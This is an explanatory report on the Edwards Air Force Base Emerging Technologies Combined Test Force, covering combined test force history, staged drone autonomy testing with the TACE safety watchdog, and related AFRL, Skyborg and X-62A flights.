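# The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force at Edwards Air Force Base: structure, mission and partners

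## What is a combined test force, and why did Edwards create one for emerging technologies?

The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force is a small United States Air Force flight-test unit at Edwards Air Force Base, in California's Mojave Desert. The Air Force activated it in July 2016 to work out how to test autonomous aircraft, whose software decides how to carry out a task that people have set. The unit was also responsible for other technologies too new or too cheap to have a test organisation of their own. It has since changed its name and its place in the hierarchy, but for its first seven years it was a combined test force, a kind of organisation that Edwards had used since the 1970s for fighters, bombers and transports.

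The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force sits near the bottom of a long chain of command. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies the service's equipment, oversees the Air Force Test Center at Edwards. The Test Center commands two test wings and a ground-test complex. One of the wings, the 412th Test Wing, runs the base, and its Operations Group oversees the flight test squadrons that do the flying. Edwards Air Force Base's *412th Test Wing* lists seven squadrons, nearly all with a named test force attached, such as the 461st for the F-35 fighter. According to a second Edwards overview, also titled *412th Test Wing*, the wing keeps about 90 aircraft and flies more than 7,400 missions a year, about 1,900 of them tests.

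Most of that work is developmental testing. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Test and Evaluation* (2025), a policy directive, developmental testing helps engineers design a system, checks that the developer has met its contract, and supplies data to the operational testers. Operational testers independently judge whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable in use. A radar could meet every figure in its contract and still fail operational testing because crews cannot keep it running in the field. For the largest programmes, the operational testers belong to a separate centre that reports directly to the Chief of Staff of the Air Force. Autonomy testing at Edwards is developmental. Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force Test Center (AFTC)* (2023) lists developmental testing of autonomous systems among the Test Center's duties.

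### Eight phases, three categories, one team

In the early jet age, the manufacturer and the Air Force took turns testing a new aircraft. By 1951, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office's *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), testing was divided into eight phases, and the two sides alternated only in the first four. The manufacturer showed in Phase I that the prototype was airworthy, Air Force pilots checked it against the contract in Phase II, the manufacturer refined it in Phase III, and Air Force pilots measured the performance and stability of the first production aircraft in Phase IV. The Air Force ran the last four phases alone: all-weather trials, functional development, operational suitability and training in an operational unit.

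This worked for simple aircraft such as the F-86 fighter, which entered service 16 months after its prototype first flew. It worked badly for the F-100. Lt. Col. Frank Everest, who flew the Phase II tests, reported serious stability and control problems and recommended substantial changes before production. The manufacturer persuaded the Air Force to get a second opinion from operational pilots. They had no training in finding stability faults but loved the aircraft's performance, and the Air Force ordered it into production. Four aircraft and two pilots were lost within a short span, by which time more than 70 aircraft had left the factory. The History Office takes the episode as proof that independent Air Force testers should come in early, but it is at least as good a proof that decision-makers need to listen to them.

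In 1958 the Air Force cut the eight phases to three categories. The contractor led Category I, which covered subsystems and basic airworthiness. The Flight Test Center led Category II, which covered fitting the subsystems into a complete aircraft, and the command that would fly the aircraft ran Category III. The contractor and the Center were each supposed to take part in the category the other led, but in practice that involvement could be slight, as it was with the F-111, a swing-wing strike aircraft of the 1960s. Its contractor began Category I in Texas in 1964. The Air Force did not find out that the aircraft was overweight and underpowered, with a very poor engine inlet and weak avionics, until it reached Edwards for Category II in January 1966. Category I was still running in 1972 and Category II in 1973, and Category III never took place. According to the History Office, the result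 was a minimally satisfactory aircraft at least five years late. The Air Force complained that the process took too long, duplicated work and involved it too late.

In response, the Defense Department returned to a policy of "fly before buy", and in 1972 the Air Force merged the test stages into developmental testing and initial operational testing. A single organisation, the combined test force, conducted both before any decision on production.

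*Combat Relevant Task* (Scrogham, 2014) describes an early relative of the combined test force, the joint test force that flew the two lightweight fighter prototypes of the 1970s, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Planners combined the three categories of testing into a single programme, and the contractors, the Flight Test Center and Tactical Air Command (the future user) took part in every phase. The contractors led the developmental testing, the Flight Test Center's team evaluated performance and flying qualities, and Tactical Air Command's pilots, who were combat veterans without test-pilot training, assessed the aircraft's value in combat. An Air Force lieutenant colonel, James Rider, directed the whole force and visited the factories with his senior staff while the prototypes were still being built. The force finished testing both aircraft within a year. The programme is a favourable case for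 judging the model, because it also had unusually little paperwork and no promise of production.

The membership of a combined test force has changed little. As Edwards Air Force Base describes it, a force today brings together government developmental testers, operational testers or other representatives of the eventual users, and the contractors who build the system. They write and fly the test programme together and analyse the same data. The commander of the flight test squadron usually directs the force as well. Sharing aircraft, maintenance crews, aircrews, missions and databases saves resources, because one flight can provide data for both contractors and operational testers. Each organisation still sets its own test requirements and reports its own results, which is meant to keep their conclusions independent.

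Oddly, the phrase "combined test force" has no entry in the glossary of the service's main test instruction, DAFI 99-103, the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021). The vocabulary there goes by function:

- A *lead developmental test organization* coordinates a programme's developmental testing and stays separate from the programme office, which manages the system's development and purchase.
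- An *executing test organization*, usually a squadron, carries out the tests under the lead organisation's supervision.
- An *integrated test team*, which operational testers and the programme manager chair jointly, draws up the test strategy and looks for redundant tests to remove.

In those terms, a combined test force is roughly an executing test organization that includes the contractor and the operational testers. The underlying idea is "integrated testing", the instruction's term for planning test events so that several independent evaluations can use the same data. A February 2025 notice moved operational testing policy to a separate Defense Department instruction, but the developmental roles described above remain.

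Critics of the combined test force model argued that budget cuts had depleted the government's corps of developmental testers and that contractors had taken over more of the work inside the test forces. Frederick Johnsen, who ran the flight-test museum at Edwards, reported their case in *Flight-Test Transformation* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). He cited Defense Science Board figures showing that developmental testing's share of the Air Force's research, development and test effort fell from about 9.8 percent in 1996 to about 7.3 percent by 2005. The figures do not measure how many test force positions moved from government to contractors.

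Maj. Gen. Curtis Bedke, who commanded the Flight Test Center from 2004 to 2007, answered that the structure was sound even if the ratio had changed. He argued that contractors and the Air Force were both heard throughout, and that the model "ensures testing is done once, and done right". Bedke was defending a system he had run, and his answer does not quite address the criticism, which was about who filled the posts. Not all the veterans in Johnsen's article wanted the earlier balance restored. Charles Adolph, a former technical director at Edwards, called cuts to experienced government testers a false economy, while Bill Flanagan, who had tested aircraft for both the Air Force and Northrop, thought the teams might need more contractor involvement.

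### The case for a new unit in 2016

These arrangements are designed for a large programme with a contract, a budget and an aircraft on the way, and autonomy had none of these in early 2016. Four months before the activation, Eaton (2016), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, told a conference audience that the wing had no developmental programme of record (a formally approved and funded acquisition) for an autonomous system. Christopher Eaton was then the wing's chief of performance and flying qualities, and later became the new unit's chief engineer. Eaton said that most autonomy work was going on at research agencies and universities and on small drones, and that full autonomy would probably reach aircraft first through small drones. Edwards was already preparing, for instance through work on TACE, a safety monitor and simulation system from Johns Hopkins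 University. Eaton argued that testers needed to work out how to test autonomy before it arrived.

The Air Force activated the Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force that July. Its director, Maj. Dan Riley, explained why in *New test force focuses on autonomy*, an article by the wing's public affairs writer, Thuloweit. The wing needed somewhere to manage a growing number of projects from companies and innovation schemes. These projects were too small for the existing test forces, which tested expensive, high-performance aircraft, while the new unit would work "in the thousands of dollars range". Riley also wanted to spare the wing "strategic surprise", meaning that technologies might arrive at Edwards before anyone there was ready to test them.

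A shortage of people was also an indirect reason for the unit. Riley said that the Air Force already had more work than people and that autonomous systems would relieve the shortage. The stronger reason was that nobody had a settled way to test such systems. Riley gave the example of a drone ordered to survey an area. The testers expect a certain route from the terrain and the weather, but the drone takes a different one, which may or may not be a fault. The unit had to produce plans and rules that would let Riley tell the commander of the Operations Group, "I don't know what it's going to do, but it's okay."

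The test force started with small drones because they were cheap, plentiful and, in Riley's words, "the primary test bed for autonomous systems". The timing also helped. In April 2016 the Air Force had published a 20-year plan for small unmanned aircraft that heavily emphasized autonomy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, had just issued new rules that allowed more commercial drone flights but kept many limits. Riley offered drone makers the use of Edwards's restricted airspace, where the military controls who may enter, to do what the FAA would not allow elsewhere. In exchange, the Air Force would learn from companies that Riley considered far ahead of the Defense Department. The founding partners included NASA and the Air Force's own civil engineers.

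The Air Force's own rules were another obstacle. *Large Aircraft Inspections with sUAS*, a briefing from April 2017 (Eaton, 2017), lists the unit's fleet as two 3DR Solo quadcopters, two eFlight Apprentice fixed-wing models and three drones from the Chinese maker DJI. Anyone could buy these aircraft in a shop, but Air Force rules treated them like every other unmanned aircraft, and Eaton judged the requirements "not conducive to quick, simple ops". Changing the rules became one of the unit's main objectives, along with developing flight-test techniques and giving outside organisations access to Edwards.

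### Two early jobs

The unit's first test came through the base's innovation team. Edwards tracks aircraft under test with telemetry antennas, which receive data from the aircraft, and the 412th Range Squadron has to calibrate them at least once a month. To do this, the squadron had to point an antenna at either the sun, which is a weak radio source, or a fixed "boresight" tower nearby, where the angle is poor for some antennas and reflections from the ground interfere. A quadcopter with a transmitter could instead hover wherever the squadron wanted a signal.

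Riley's unit had planned the flight for the end of November 2016 but flew it on 13 February 2017. Thuloweit (2017), in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts its first test*, describes three sorties, each on a fresh battery, up to 500 feet above the ground and 3,000 feet from the antennas. The engineers wanted to know whether the drone could hover precisely enough and transmit strongly enough in three frequency bands. They planned to compare the short-range results with those from the tower method and the long-range results with those from the sun. The team achieved its goal of one calibration in each band at each distance. Meeting this modest standard showed that the squadron could get a calibration from a drone, but not whether the calibration was better than the ones it already had.

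On 6 March the unit flew a quadcopter around a C-17 transport to see whether maintainers could inspect the outside of the aircraft by video. The idea came from an online video of an airline doing the same. Staff Sgt. Joshua Jaburek, a C-17 maintainer, said that people on top of the aircraft may walk only on certain parts and must unhook and rehook a safety harness every few feet (Thuloweit, 2017, *First use of sUAS to inspect plane lessens load for maintainers*). A drone might cut the inspection from 45 minutes to an hour down to a few minutes. Riley said the test was so successful that the maintainers used its data to sign off their external preflight inspection, a first for the Air Force.

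Eaton's briefing seven weeks later was less positive. A run around the C-17 had taken about 15 minutes. The live picture was not high-definition, the camera had no zoom, and the battery limited how long the drone could hover over a suspect spot. Eaton concluded that drone inspection was feasible and useful but that the system tested was "not adequate as designed". The two accounts are compatible, since maintainers can accept one inspection by video without the equipment being fit for daily use, but Eaton's is the better guide to what the test achieved. Riley also wanted to make it easier to get approval for flying small drones near the airfield, which had been "frowned upon". Each safe flight helped with that, regardless of picture quality. On 16 March the unit inspected a B-52 bomber on an active ramp while maintainers worked on it.

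Both jobs tested new uses for small drones and the paperwork needed to fly them. Neither tested the kind of autonomy involved in Riley's survey drone. A person flew the antenna quadcopter, which used satellite navigation to hold its position.

### A test force without an aircraft programme

A combined test force usually exists because the Air Force is buying something. Its main customer is a programme office, and the 412th Test Wing writes its standard reports primarily for that office, according to *412 TW Technical Report Program* (2023). Such a force can be very large. Inside Defense reported one of roughly 230 people for a single missile programme, the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent. The Emerging Technologies unit had no such programme. It bought its drones off the shelf, took its early jobs from colleagues on the base and from the internet, and did not work alongside a manufacturer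 whose product was being tested. *Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force*, a photo caption by Ball from June 2017, gives the unit's purpose as promoting innovation on Edwards.

Some of the older pattern survived. In the antenna job, the range squadron was the user, and an expert from JT3, the contractor that supports the range, first suggested the idea. In the C-17 job, the maintainers judged the video as it came in. But there was no one to take the result further. Eaton said "we're testers, not system developers", and so asked for a community of users and a point of contact in acquisition to develop the inspection drone.

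Edwards also had a Hypersonic Combined Test Force, another unit focused on a technology, in this case flight above five times the speed of sound. It belonged to the 412th Test Wing until a realignment reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Emerging Technologies unit has a broader scope than a single field, covering technologies that do not yet have a test unit of their own. The 412th Test Wing's *Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force Ready for Flight at Edwards* (2023) records that in June 2023 the wing placed the Emerging Technologies unit in a larger combined test force, alongside the test forces for the F-16 fighter and the T-7A trainer.

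## How does the unit test an aircraft that makes its own decisions?

In a conventional flight test, the pilot works through a list of test points. Each one is a set manoeuvre at a set height and speed, and engineers compare what the aircraft did with what they had predicted. This comparison doesn't work for Riley's survey drone, because its unexpected route might be better than the one the engineers predicted. A second flight might not show whether the route was better either, because the drone reacts to what it senses, and the wind and traffic will have changed.

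Adding test points is of limited help. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly forces that an autonomous system may meet, and says the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Engineers can test an ordinary aircraft at a few speeds and use aerodynamics to predict its behaviour at others. Software that has learned from data may have no such physical model, so good behaviour at two test points is weak evidence of how it will behave between them.

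The test can also be dangerous. Testers want to put the software in situations it might handle badly, and it might then fly the aircraft off the range or into another aircraft. To reduce this risk, the unit restricted how much was new on any one flight and added a safety monitor that takes control when the software breaks a limit.

### One new part at a time

Eaton, Chong and Maciejewski (2017), in *Services-Based Testing of Autonomy (SBTA)*, set out the method. Eaton developed it with two professors at Colorado State University, where he was studying for a doctorate. A "service" here is any software or hardware that helps an aircraft act autonomously, such as a route-planning algorithm, a sensor, or the two together. Fitting a new service to an existing military aircraft is slow and expensive, so Eaton wanted to test it first on a cheap aircraft that the testers already understood. The work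 goes in this order:

1. Testers fly the basic aircraft and check its performance. The results become a baseline, and many autonomy algorithms need them anyway, because they depend on knowing what the aircraft can do.
2. Engineers install a common software architecture, and the testers check that the aircraft still flies and communicates properly.
3. Engineers add a new service, and the testers confirm that it exchanges messages with the rest of the aircraft as it did in the laboratory.
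4. The testers find out how well the service does its job.

Eaton chose Unmanned Systems Autonomy Services (UxAS), software from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), as the common architecture. UxAS divides a mission among separate programs. One might assign tasks to aircraft while another plans their paths. The programs interact only through messages in an agreed format, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the others. UxAS already had an area search much like the job of Riley's survey drone. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) explains that the search lays lanes across the area and spaces them according to how much ground the sensor covers.

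Eaton's plan also moved each service up through larger aircraft. Testers could try a tracking algorithm on a very small drone with a simulated target, while other engineers were still developing the real sensor. They would then test the sensor and the algorithm together on a bigger drone, and finally move the combination to a different type of aircraft to see whether it still worked. The Air Force sorts small drones into three groups, which Eaton and colleagues give as follows:

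| Group | Weight | Normal operating altitude | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 lb | Below 1,200 ft above the ground | Under 100 knots |
| 2 | 21 to 55 lb | Below 3,500 ft above the ground | Under 250 knots |
| 3 | Over 55 and under 1,320 lb | Below about 18,000 ft | Under 250 knots |

The first aircraft was the Lynx, a hand-launched drone from Swift Radioplanes with a 7.5-foot wingspan. It weighs 6.6 pounds empty, cruises at about 31 knots and can carry only 1.6 pounds, which limits the sensors it can carry. Eaton planned to follow it with the Penguin and the Arcturus T-20, or something similar, between 2018 and 2020. The T-20 can carry 75 pounds, but neither aircraft exceeds 75 knots. Fuel for drones like these costs at most tens of dollars an hour, while operating a military aircraft costs thousands. The Air Force also requires much less proof that the drones are airworthy, because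 it is not adding them to its fleet.

### A watchdog between the software and the autopilot

The safety monitor, Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE), came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, which had been demonstrating autonomous drones for years. William D'Amico, one of three people who proposed the monitor, recalled in an interview in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (Barton, 2025) that observers of those demonstrations kept asking how anyone could know that the autonomy would really work. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the military's test ranges, paid for TACE.

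TACE sits between the computer that runs the autonomy and the autopilot, which does the basic flying. In normal flight it passes the autonomy's commands to the autopilot and sends back the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. Meanwhile a program called the watchdog compares the aircraft's state with limits that the test director chose before take-off. It looks for four kinds of violation:

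- The aircraft crosses a boundary, either the outer fence of the test area or the edge of a no-go zone inside it.
- It comes too close to another aircraft.
- It exceeds one of its own limits, such as the maximum bank angle.
- It loses its radio link with the ground.

When the watchdog detects a violation, it cuts off the autonomy and commands the autopilot itself. Usually it sends the aircraft to circle at a safe point chosen in advance. APL's engineers call this the "Al Haig button", named for the secretary of state who announced that he was in charge after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981. The flight can then continue. The test director reviews what happened and repeats the exercise, changes its conditions or moves on to the next one. As a backup to the watchdog, a person on the ground can command the autopilot directly through the drone's ordinary radio control.

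The testers at Edwards influenced TACE's design. The first organisation to adopt it, the Navy's Atlantic Test Range, wanted only a ground-based aid for keeping a drone inside a corridor, with no extra computer on board. Engineers at Edwards wanted to test autonomy and worried that a fault in it might disable a watchdog running on the same processor. APL therefore put the autonomy and the watchdog on separate Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers.

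Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. They do not have to prove in advance that a complicated program will always behave correctly, as long as a separate, more predictable monitor can stop it in time. The approach was already in use beyond small drones. Edwards's modified F-16, now the X-62A, had a system that returned it to normal control when it broke a safety limit. According to Eaton and colleagues, an aircraft can check its own limits and the fence on board, but it may need data from the ground to avoid other aircraft. This possible need for ground data is a good reason to treat a lost link as a violation in itself.

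A test director watching two slow drones could probably intervene by hand, but D'Amico says in Barton that people cannot do this reliably when the aircraft are out of sight, a swarm is moving fast or the test link drops.

TACE also controls the information that the autonomy software receives. This allows live-virtual-constructive (LVC) testing, which combines real aircraft with simulated ones. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means that both are simulated. Software on the ground generates aircraft, vehicles or threats, and TACE sends data about them to the drone as if its sensors had detected them. A single drone can thus encounter many simulated aircraft and threats while flying in almost empty airspace. The testers can also simulate jammed satellite navigation or a broken radio link. For an aircraft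 like the Lynx, which can barely carry a sensor, most tests depend on such simulation.

### Two drones and a vehicle that was not there

Lutz and colleagues report ten short scenarios, or vignettes, run on the Lynx "in support of EAFB [Edwards Air Force Base] testing". The scenarios grew steadily harder and together covered all four kinds of violation. The paper describes one in detail.

Two Lynx drones leave the same holding point above the small-drone area at Edwards's North Base and search together for a ground vehicle. The vehicle exists only in AFSIM, a military simulation program, driving around a racetrack-shaped course. One drone detects it and sends the vehicle's position to the other, which flies over to join in. As it approaches, the second drone comes closer to the first than the safety rules allow, and the watchdog takes over. Both drones abandon the vehicle and fly to different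 loiter points.

The autonomy may have worked correctly. The drones were supposed to find the vehicle and cooperate, and doing so led them to break the limit. The watchdog's intervention was also correct, since two real aircraft were converging on an imaginary target. An intervention therefore starts an investigation. The questions D'Amico lists are whether the algorithm failed, whether its picture of the world was accurate, and whether the override worked as it should.

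The developers, assessing their own product, concluded that the vignettes had brought TACE to technology readiness level 6, the stage at which a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. The autonomy software on board was also APL's, a stand-in called the Autonomy Tool Kit. The exercise mainly tested the watchdog and the simulation. It did not show how well TACE would work with unfamiliar software from another company, as the unit eventually intended it to.

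### From a hand-launched drone to a jet

The Air Force dates the unit's "first autonomy flight test" to 26–28 February 2019, after Lutz and colleagues had published their paper. APL probably ran the ten vignettes in 2018, before the unit conducted its own first test. Eaton and colleagues write that the unit had given three Lynx drones to APL, which would modify them and finish with a demonstration in the summer of 2018. D'Amico places the programme's simple early demonstrations at Phillips Army Airfield in Maryland and treats testing by Edwards staff as a later step. Where the vignettes took place is less clear. Lutz and colleagues say that the vignettes used the "EAFB test range topography", which could mean flights over Edwards or flights elsewhere with a map of Edwards loaded into the software.

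For the three-day test in February, the team launched a Lynx by hand and let an algorithm command it without direct human involvement. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports that TACE turned the drone back towards its safe area as it approached a virtual border, and that the drone tracked a simulated ground vehicle without human commands. Capt. Riley Livermore, who led the unit's autonomy work, called this "human ON the loop", meaning that a person supervises but does not steer. He expected another flight within weeks. If the TACE flights succeeded, the unit would declare an initial ability to test autonomy.

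The next flight the base publicised, on 25 July 2019, used a much faster aircraft, a jet-powered model about 12 feet long and capable of about 250 knots (Casem, 2019, *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*). The flight was part of AFRL's Skyborg autonomy programme. The aircraft was probably the Shockwave, which the unit later named as the predecessor of its next jet. Jeff Jessen, by then the unit's chief engineer, said the plan was to let the autonomy fly the aircraft out of its safe area on purpose, so that TACE would have to take over and bring it back.

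The earlier aircraft had flown at 30 knots. At the same bank angle, an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed, so at 250 knots it is about 70 times as large. The aircraft also covers more than 400 feet per second, compared with about 50 at 30 knots. A watchdog that reacts in time on a Lynx could easily react too late on a jet, so the July flight was a worthwhile test of the same software. Casem's article gives the purpose of the flight but not how often TACE took over or how far the jet went past the boundary.

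Eaton's plan had suggested a slower progression, with the Penguin and the T-20 coming after the Lynx and before any aircraft as fast as the jet. The developers had also been cautious about larger aircraft. In the briefing *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, D'Amico and Young (2018) answered "yes" to a fully autonomous Group 1 drone in the near term and "no" to one in Group 3 or above. The jet flight does not contradict them, because the unit was testing a safety net and did not present the aircraft as fully autonomous.

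In March 2020 the unit flew a second jet, the Renegade, five times. The Renegade is a commercial turbine-powered model in Group 3 that can reach about 200 knots and has more room for fuel and equipment than the Shockwave. Casem's *ET-CTF completes new test bed flight tests* calls it an autonomous test bed, but Capt. Steve DiMaio of the unit described the flights as function checks. The team was tuning the autopilot and gradually extending the range of conditions in which the jet could fly safely. In Eaton's sequence, this is the first step, before any new autonomy goes on board. Lt. Col. David Aparicio, the unit's director, said the flights had proved that such an aircraft was viable at higher speeds than in earlier campaigns. The speed comparison is true for the Lynx but doubtful for the Shockwave, since DiMaio said the Renegade was "not necessarily faster". COVID-19 staffing limits then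 put further flights on hold.

### Safe is not the same as good

These flights are reasonable evidence that a watchdog can keep a small, slow drone inside simple limits, but much weaker evidence about the autonomy. The number of interventions doesn't measure how well a mission went. A drone that only circled its launch point would survey nothing and never trigger the watchdog, while the two cooperative drones in the vignette triggered it by doing what the testers had asked. An intervention also prevents testers from seeing what the autonomy would have done next.

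Testers need other data to judge performance. Eaton and colleagues want an independent record of where the aircraft was, and enough information about its condition to avoid blaming the autonomy for a mechanical problem. For Riley's drone, testers would also need to know why it chose its route. Lutz and colleagues planned to explore "white box" testing, in which testers can see how the software works inside, but only after combining TACE with UxAS. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar method called "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the system perceived and how it reached a decision so that testers can tell a bad sensor reading from bad reasoning. The guidebook adds that these records may not be enough to explain some AI components.

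A drone that can follow a vehicle using simulated detections may still fail to find a real one through dust or glare. The guidebook lists the accuracy of the simulated world among the main limitations of LVC testing. To account for this, Eaton's method adds the real sensor at a later stage.

Eaton and colleagues also use this staged approach to address the problem of size. They argue that by the time a service reaches its final aircraft, the remaining concerns should be "solely platform-unique implementation differences". That seems too confident, because they also say that many algorithms need information about what their aircraft can do. A change of aircraft may therefore affect the decisions themselves. The guidebook favors small, cheap test aircraft for their speed and low risk, but warns that they may behave differently from the full-scale system, lack its computing power and miss important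 interactions between its parts. Eaton and colleagues expected their method to save money and time, but left it to later studies to show whether it worked.

The Pentagon has since recommended much of the same approach. Its guidebook suggests testing first in simulation, then on low-cost drones, then on a fighter-sized stand-in such as the X-62A, and finally on the operational aircraft. It cites Johns Hopkins APL's work on TACE as a resource for run-time assurance. APL later supplied TACE to Autonomy Prime, another Air Force programme for testing autonomy quickly and cheaply. APL lists Chris Eaton as its TACE project manager.

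Run-time assurance becomes harder as tasks become more demanding. According to the guidebook, defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. For two drones searching a field, a fence and a minimum distance between them are enough. Jessen hoped to use TACE for "air combat-type maneuvers", where aircraft approach each other deliberately and the safe distance depends on their closing speed and direction.

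The guidebook also proposes "task-based certification", which resembles the way the military qualifies people. Testers would approve a system for particular tasks once it had performed them well enough in realistic scenarios, and extend the approval as evidence accumulated. Under this scheme, Riley's assurance to the commander about the survey drone would cover only certain tasks, which might include surveying open desert in daylight but not yet a town at night.

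## What do the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Test Pilot School and DARPA each do?

The Emerging Technologies unit owned its small drones, but the safety monitor it tested on them came from Johns Hopkins, and the common software it planned to use came from AFRL. From the start, the unit expected to work with partners. In 2016 Thuloweit listed them as commercial firms, NASA, two Air Force support centres and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The support centres, one for civil engineering and one for security forces, already used small drones.

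AFRL, DARPA and the USAF Test Pilot School have led the best-known AI flights at Edwards. AFRL develops autonomy software and has paid for some of the equipment used to test it. The school owns the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. DARPA sets a research problem, funds the work and has contractors write much of the software. The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force ran test flights for AFRL's Skyborg programme, but the Air Force's releases on the X-62A flights do not mention the test force.

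### AFRL and Skyborg

Skyborg was AFRL's attempt to build one autonomy system that the government would own and could install on many kinds of drone. In 2019 the Air Force made it one of three "Vanguard" programmes, a label for research it wanted to move into service quickly. According to AFRL's *Skyborg*, a single team combined staff from the laboratory and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys the service's aircraft. Eaton's inspection drone never had a purchasing organisation of this kind.

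The unit flew a small jet for Skyborg in July 2019. On 29 April 2021, the Skyborg team demonstrated the software on a Kratos UTAP-22 drone at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. On 24 June, it flew the same software release on another company's aircraft, the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, during Orange Flag at Edwards. The 412th Test Wing holds this event three times a year to test how many aircraft and other systems work together. Its operations director called the MQ-20 flight the first known test of an autonomously operated drone in such an event, as Del Aguila reported in *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag* (2021).

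According to a photo caption by Arellano in *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag*, the MQ-20 started up at El Mirage Airfield, outside the base. A safety pilot brought the drone to steady, level flight before the operator handed control to the software. AFRL's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* describes what followed as basic behaviours. The software followed navigation commands, reacted to virtual boundaries and kept the aircraft within its flight limits, while people monitored it from a ground station. The flight lasted two and a half hours.

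These results give some support to Eaton's idea that engineers can develop autonomy on one aircraft and move it to another. The Skyborg team moved its autonomy from one manufacturer's aircraft to another's in under two months. But holding a course and staying inside a boundary are the easiest behaviours to transfer, and the flights provide little evidence about whether harder decisions would transfer too.

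On 26 October 2021 the team flew two MQ-20s at the next Orange Flag. The drones communicated with each other to coordinate their flight, followed commands and stayed inside their boundaries. Edwards AFB's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag* reports that later events would add crewed aircraft to the drone team.

The Air Force's releases on both flights call the unit, then under Lt. Col. Adam Brooks, the "executing agent" for Skyborg's test missions at the 412th Test Wing. Neither release defines the term, but it is close to "executing test organization" in the Air Force's test instruction. If the two terms mean the same thing, the unit ran the flights at Edwards, while the Skyborg team supplied the software and decided what to demonstrate. AFRL adds that the unit provided "critical infrastructure support and test expertise", but does not say who employed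 the safety pilot.

This was still a large step for the unit, which had never worked on a Group 5 drone. Group 5 is the largest class, for drones that weigh more than 1,320 pounds and operate above 18,000 feet. The unit's first autonomy test, two years earlier, had used the hand-launched Lynx.

Skyborg has since ended, and its work has moved into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying semi-autonomous drones to fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). As of September, it planned to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported on 1 December that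 the General Atomics model had fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave, after a similar test of Anduril's model in July.

### The Test Pilot School's F-16

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, began flying in the 1990s as an F-16 that could imitate other aircraft, so a test pilot could use it to learn how a C-17 transport handles. The Test Pilot School, which trains the Air Force's test pilots and engineers, took over the aircraft in 2001, when it was nearly scrapped. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* reports that AFRL later spent about $15 million upgrading it. The upgrade included a Lockheed Martin computer system that can host autonomy software from different developers.

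The aircraft has two seats. An F-16 instructor with special training sits in the back, and in December 2022 only three people held that qualification. The person in front usually controls the simulation and supervises the autonomy. A test flight goes in this order:

1. The pilot takes the aircraft to the right height and speed.
2. The person in front loads a model of the aircraft to imitate, and the pilot engages it. Even for F-16 tests the crew loads a simulated F-16, to remove the quirks of this particular airframe.
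3. The person in front picks an autonomy program on a tablet.
4. A button in the cockpit hands control to the program.

The pilot can switch off the simulation and the autonomy at any time and return to normal F-16 controls. The simulation system also disengages automatically if the aircraft breaks preset limits, which the school's research director, Chris Cotting, called a "safety sandbox". The system works on the same principle as TACE, the watchdog on the unit's small drones, except that it returns control to a pilot on board.

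The first AI campaign, in December 2022, tested agents (AI programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres) from two programmes against simulated opponents. AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations supplied agents for one-on-one fights beyond visual range, and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) supplied agents for dogfights, which take place within sight of the opponent. AFRL reports that engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes, and that the two sometimes flew within hours of each other. The AFRL team could also change an agent after a flight and fly it again the same day. An ordinary aircraft would need a new safety review for changes to its flight software, but here the limits and the safety pilot stayed the same whatever the agent did.

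AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense reported that the first flights were delayed from 1 December to 9 December, and that there were about eight sorties for ACE and six for AFRL's programme. AFRL's total is safer because the Breaking Defense figures are approximate, but AFRL's dates probably reflect the planned schedule. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the flights had revealed no "major problems" with DARPA's software, only some differences from the simulations.

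In September 2023, ACE's agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16, the school's deputy commandant says in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

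Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another aircraft without frightening the crew. This does not show how often the automatic limits disengaged the software, and Kohler does not report who won. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as a way to start testing AI in the air, with lessons for any other task, rather than as a contest to win.

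### Guardrails

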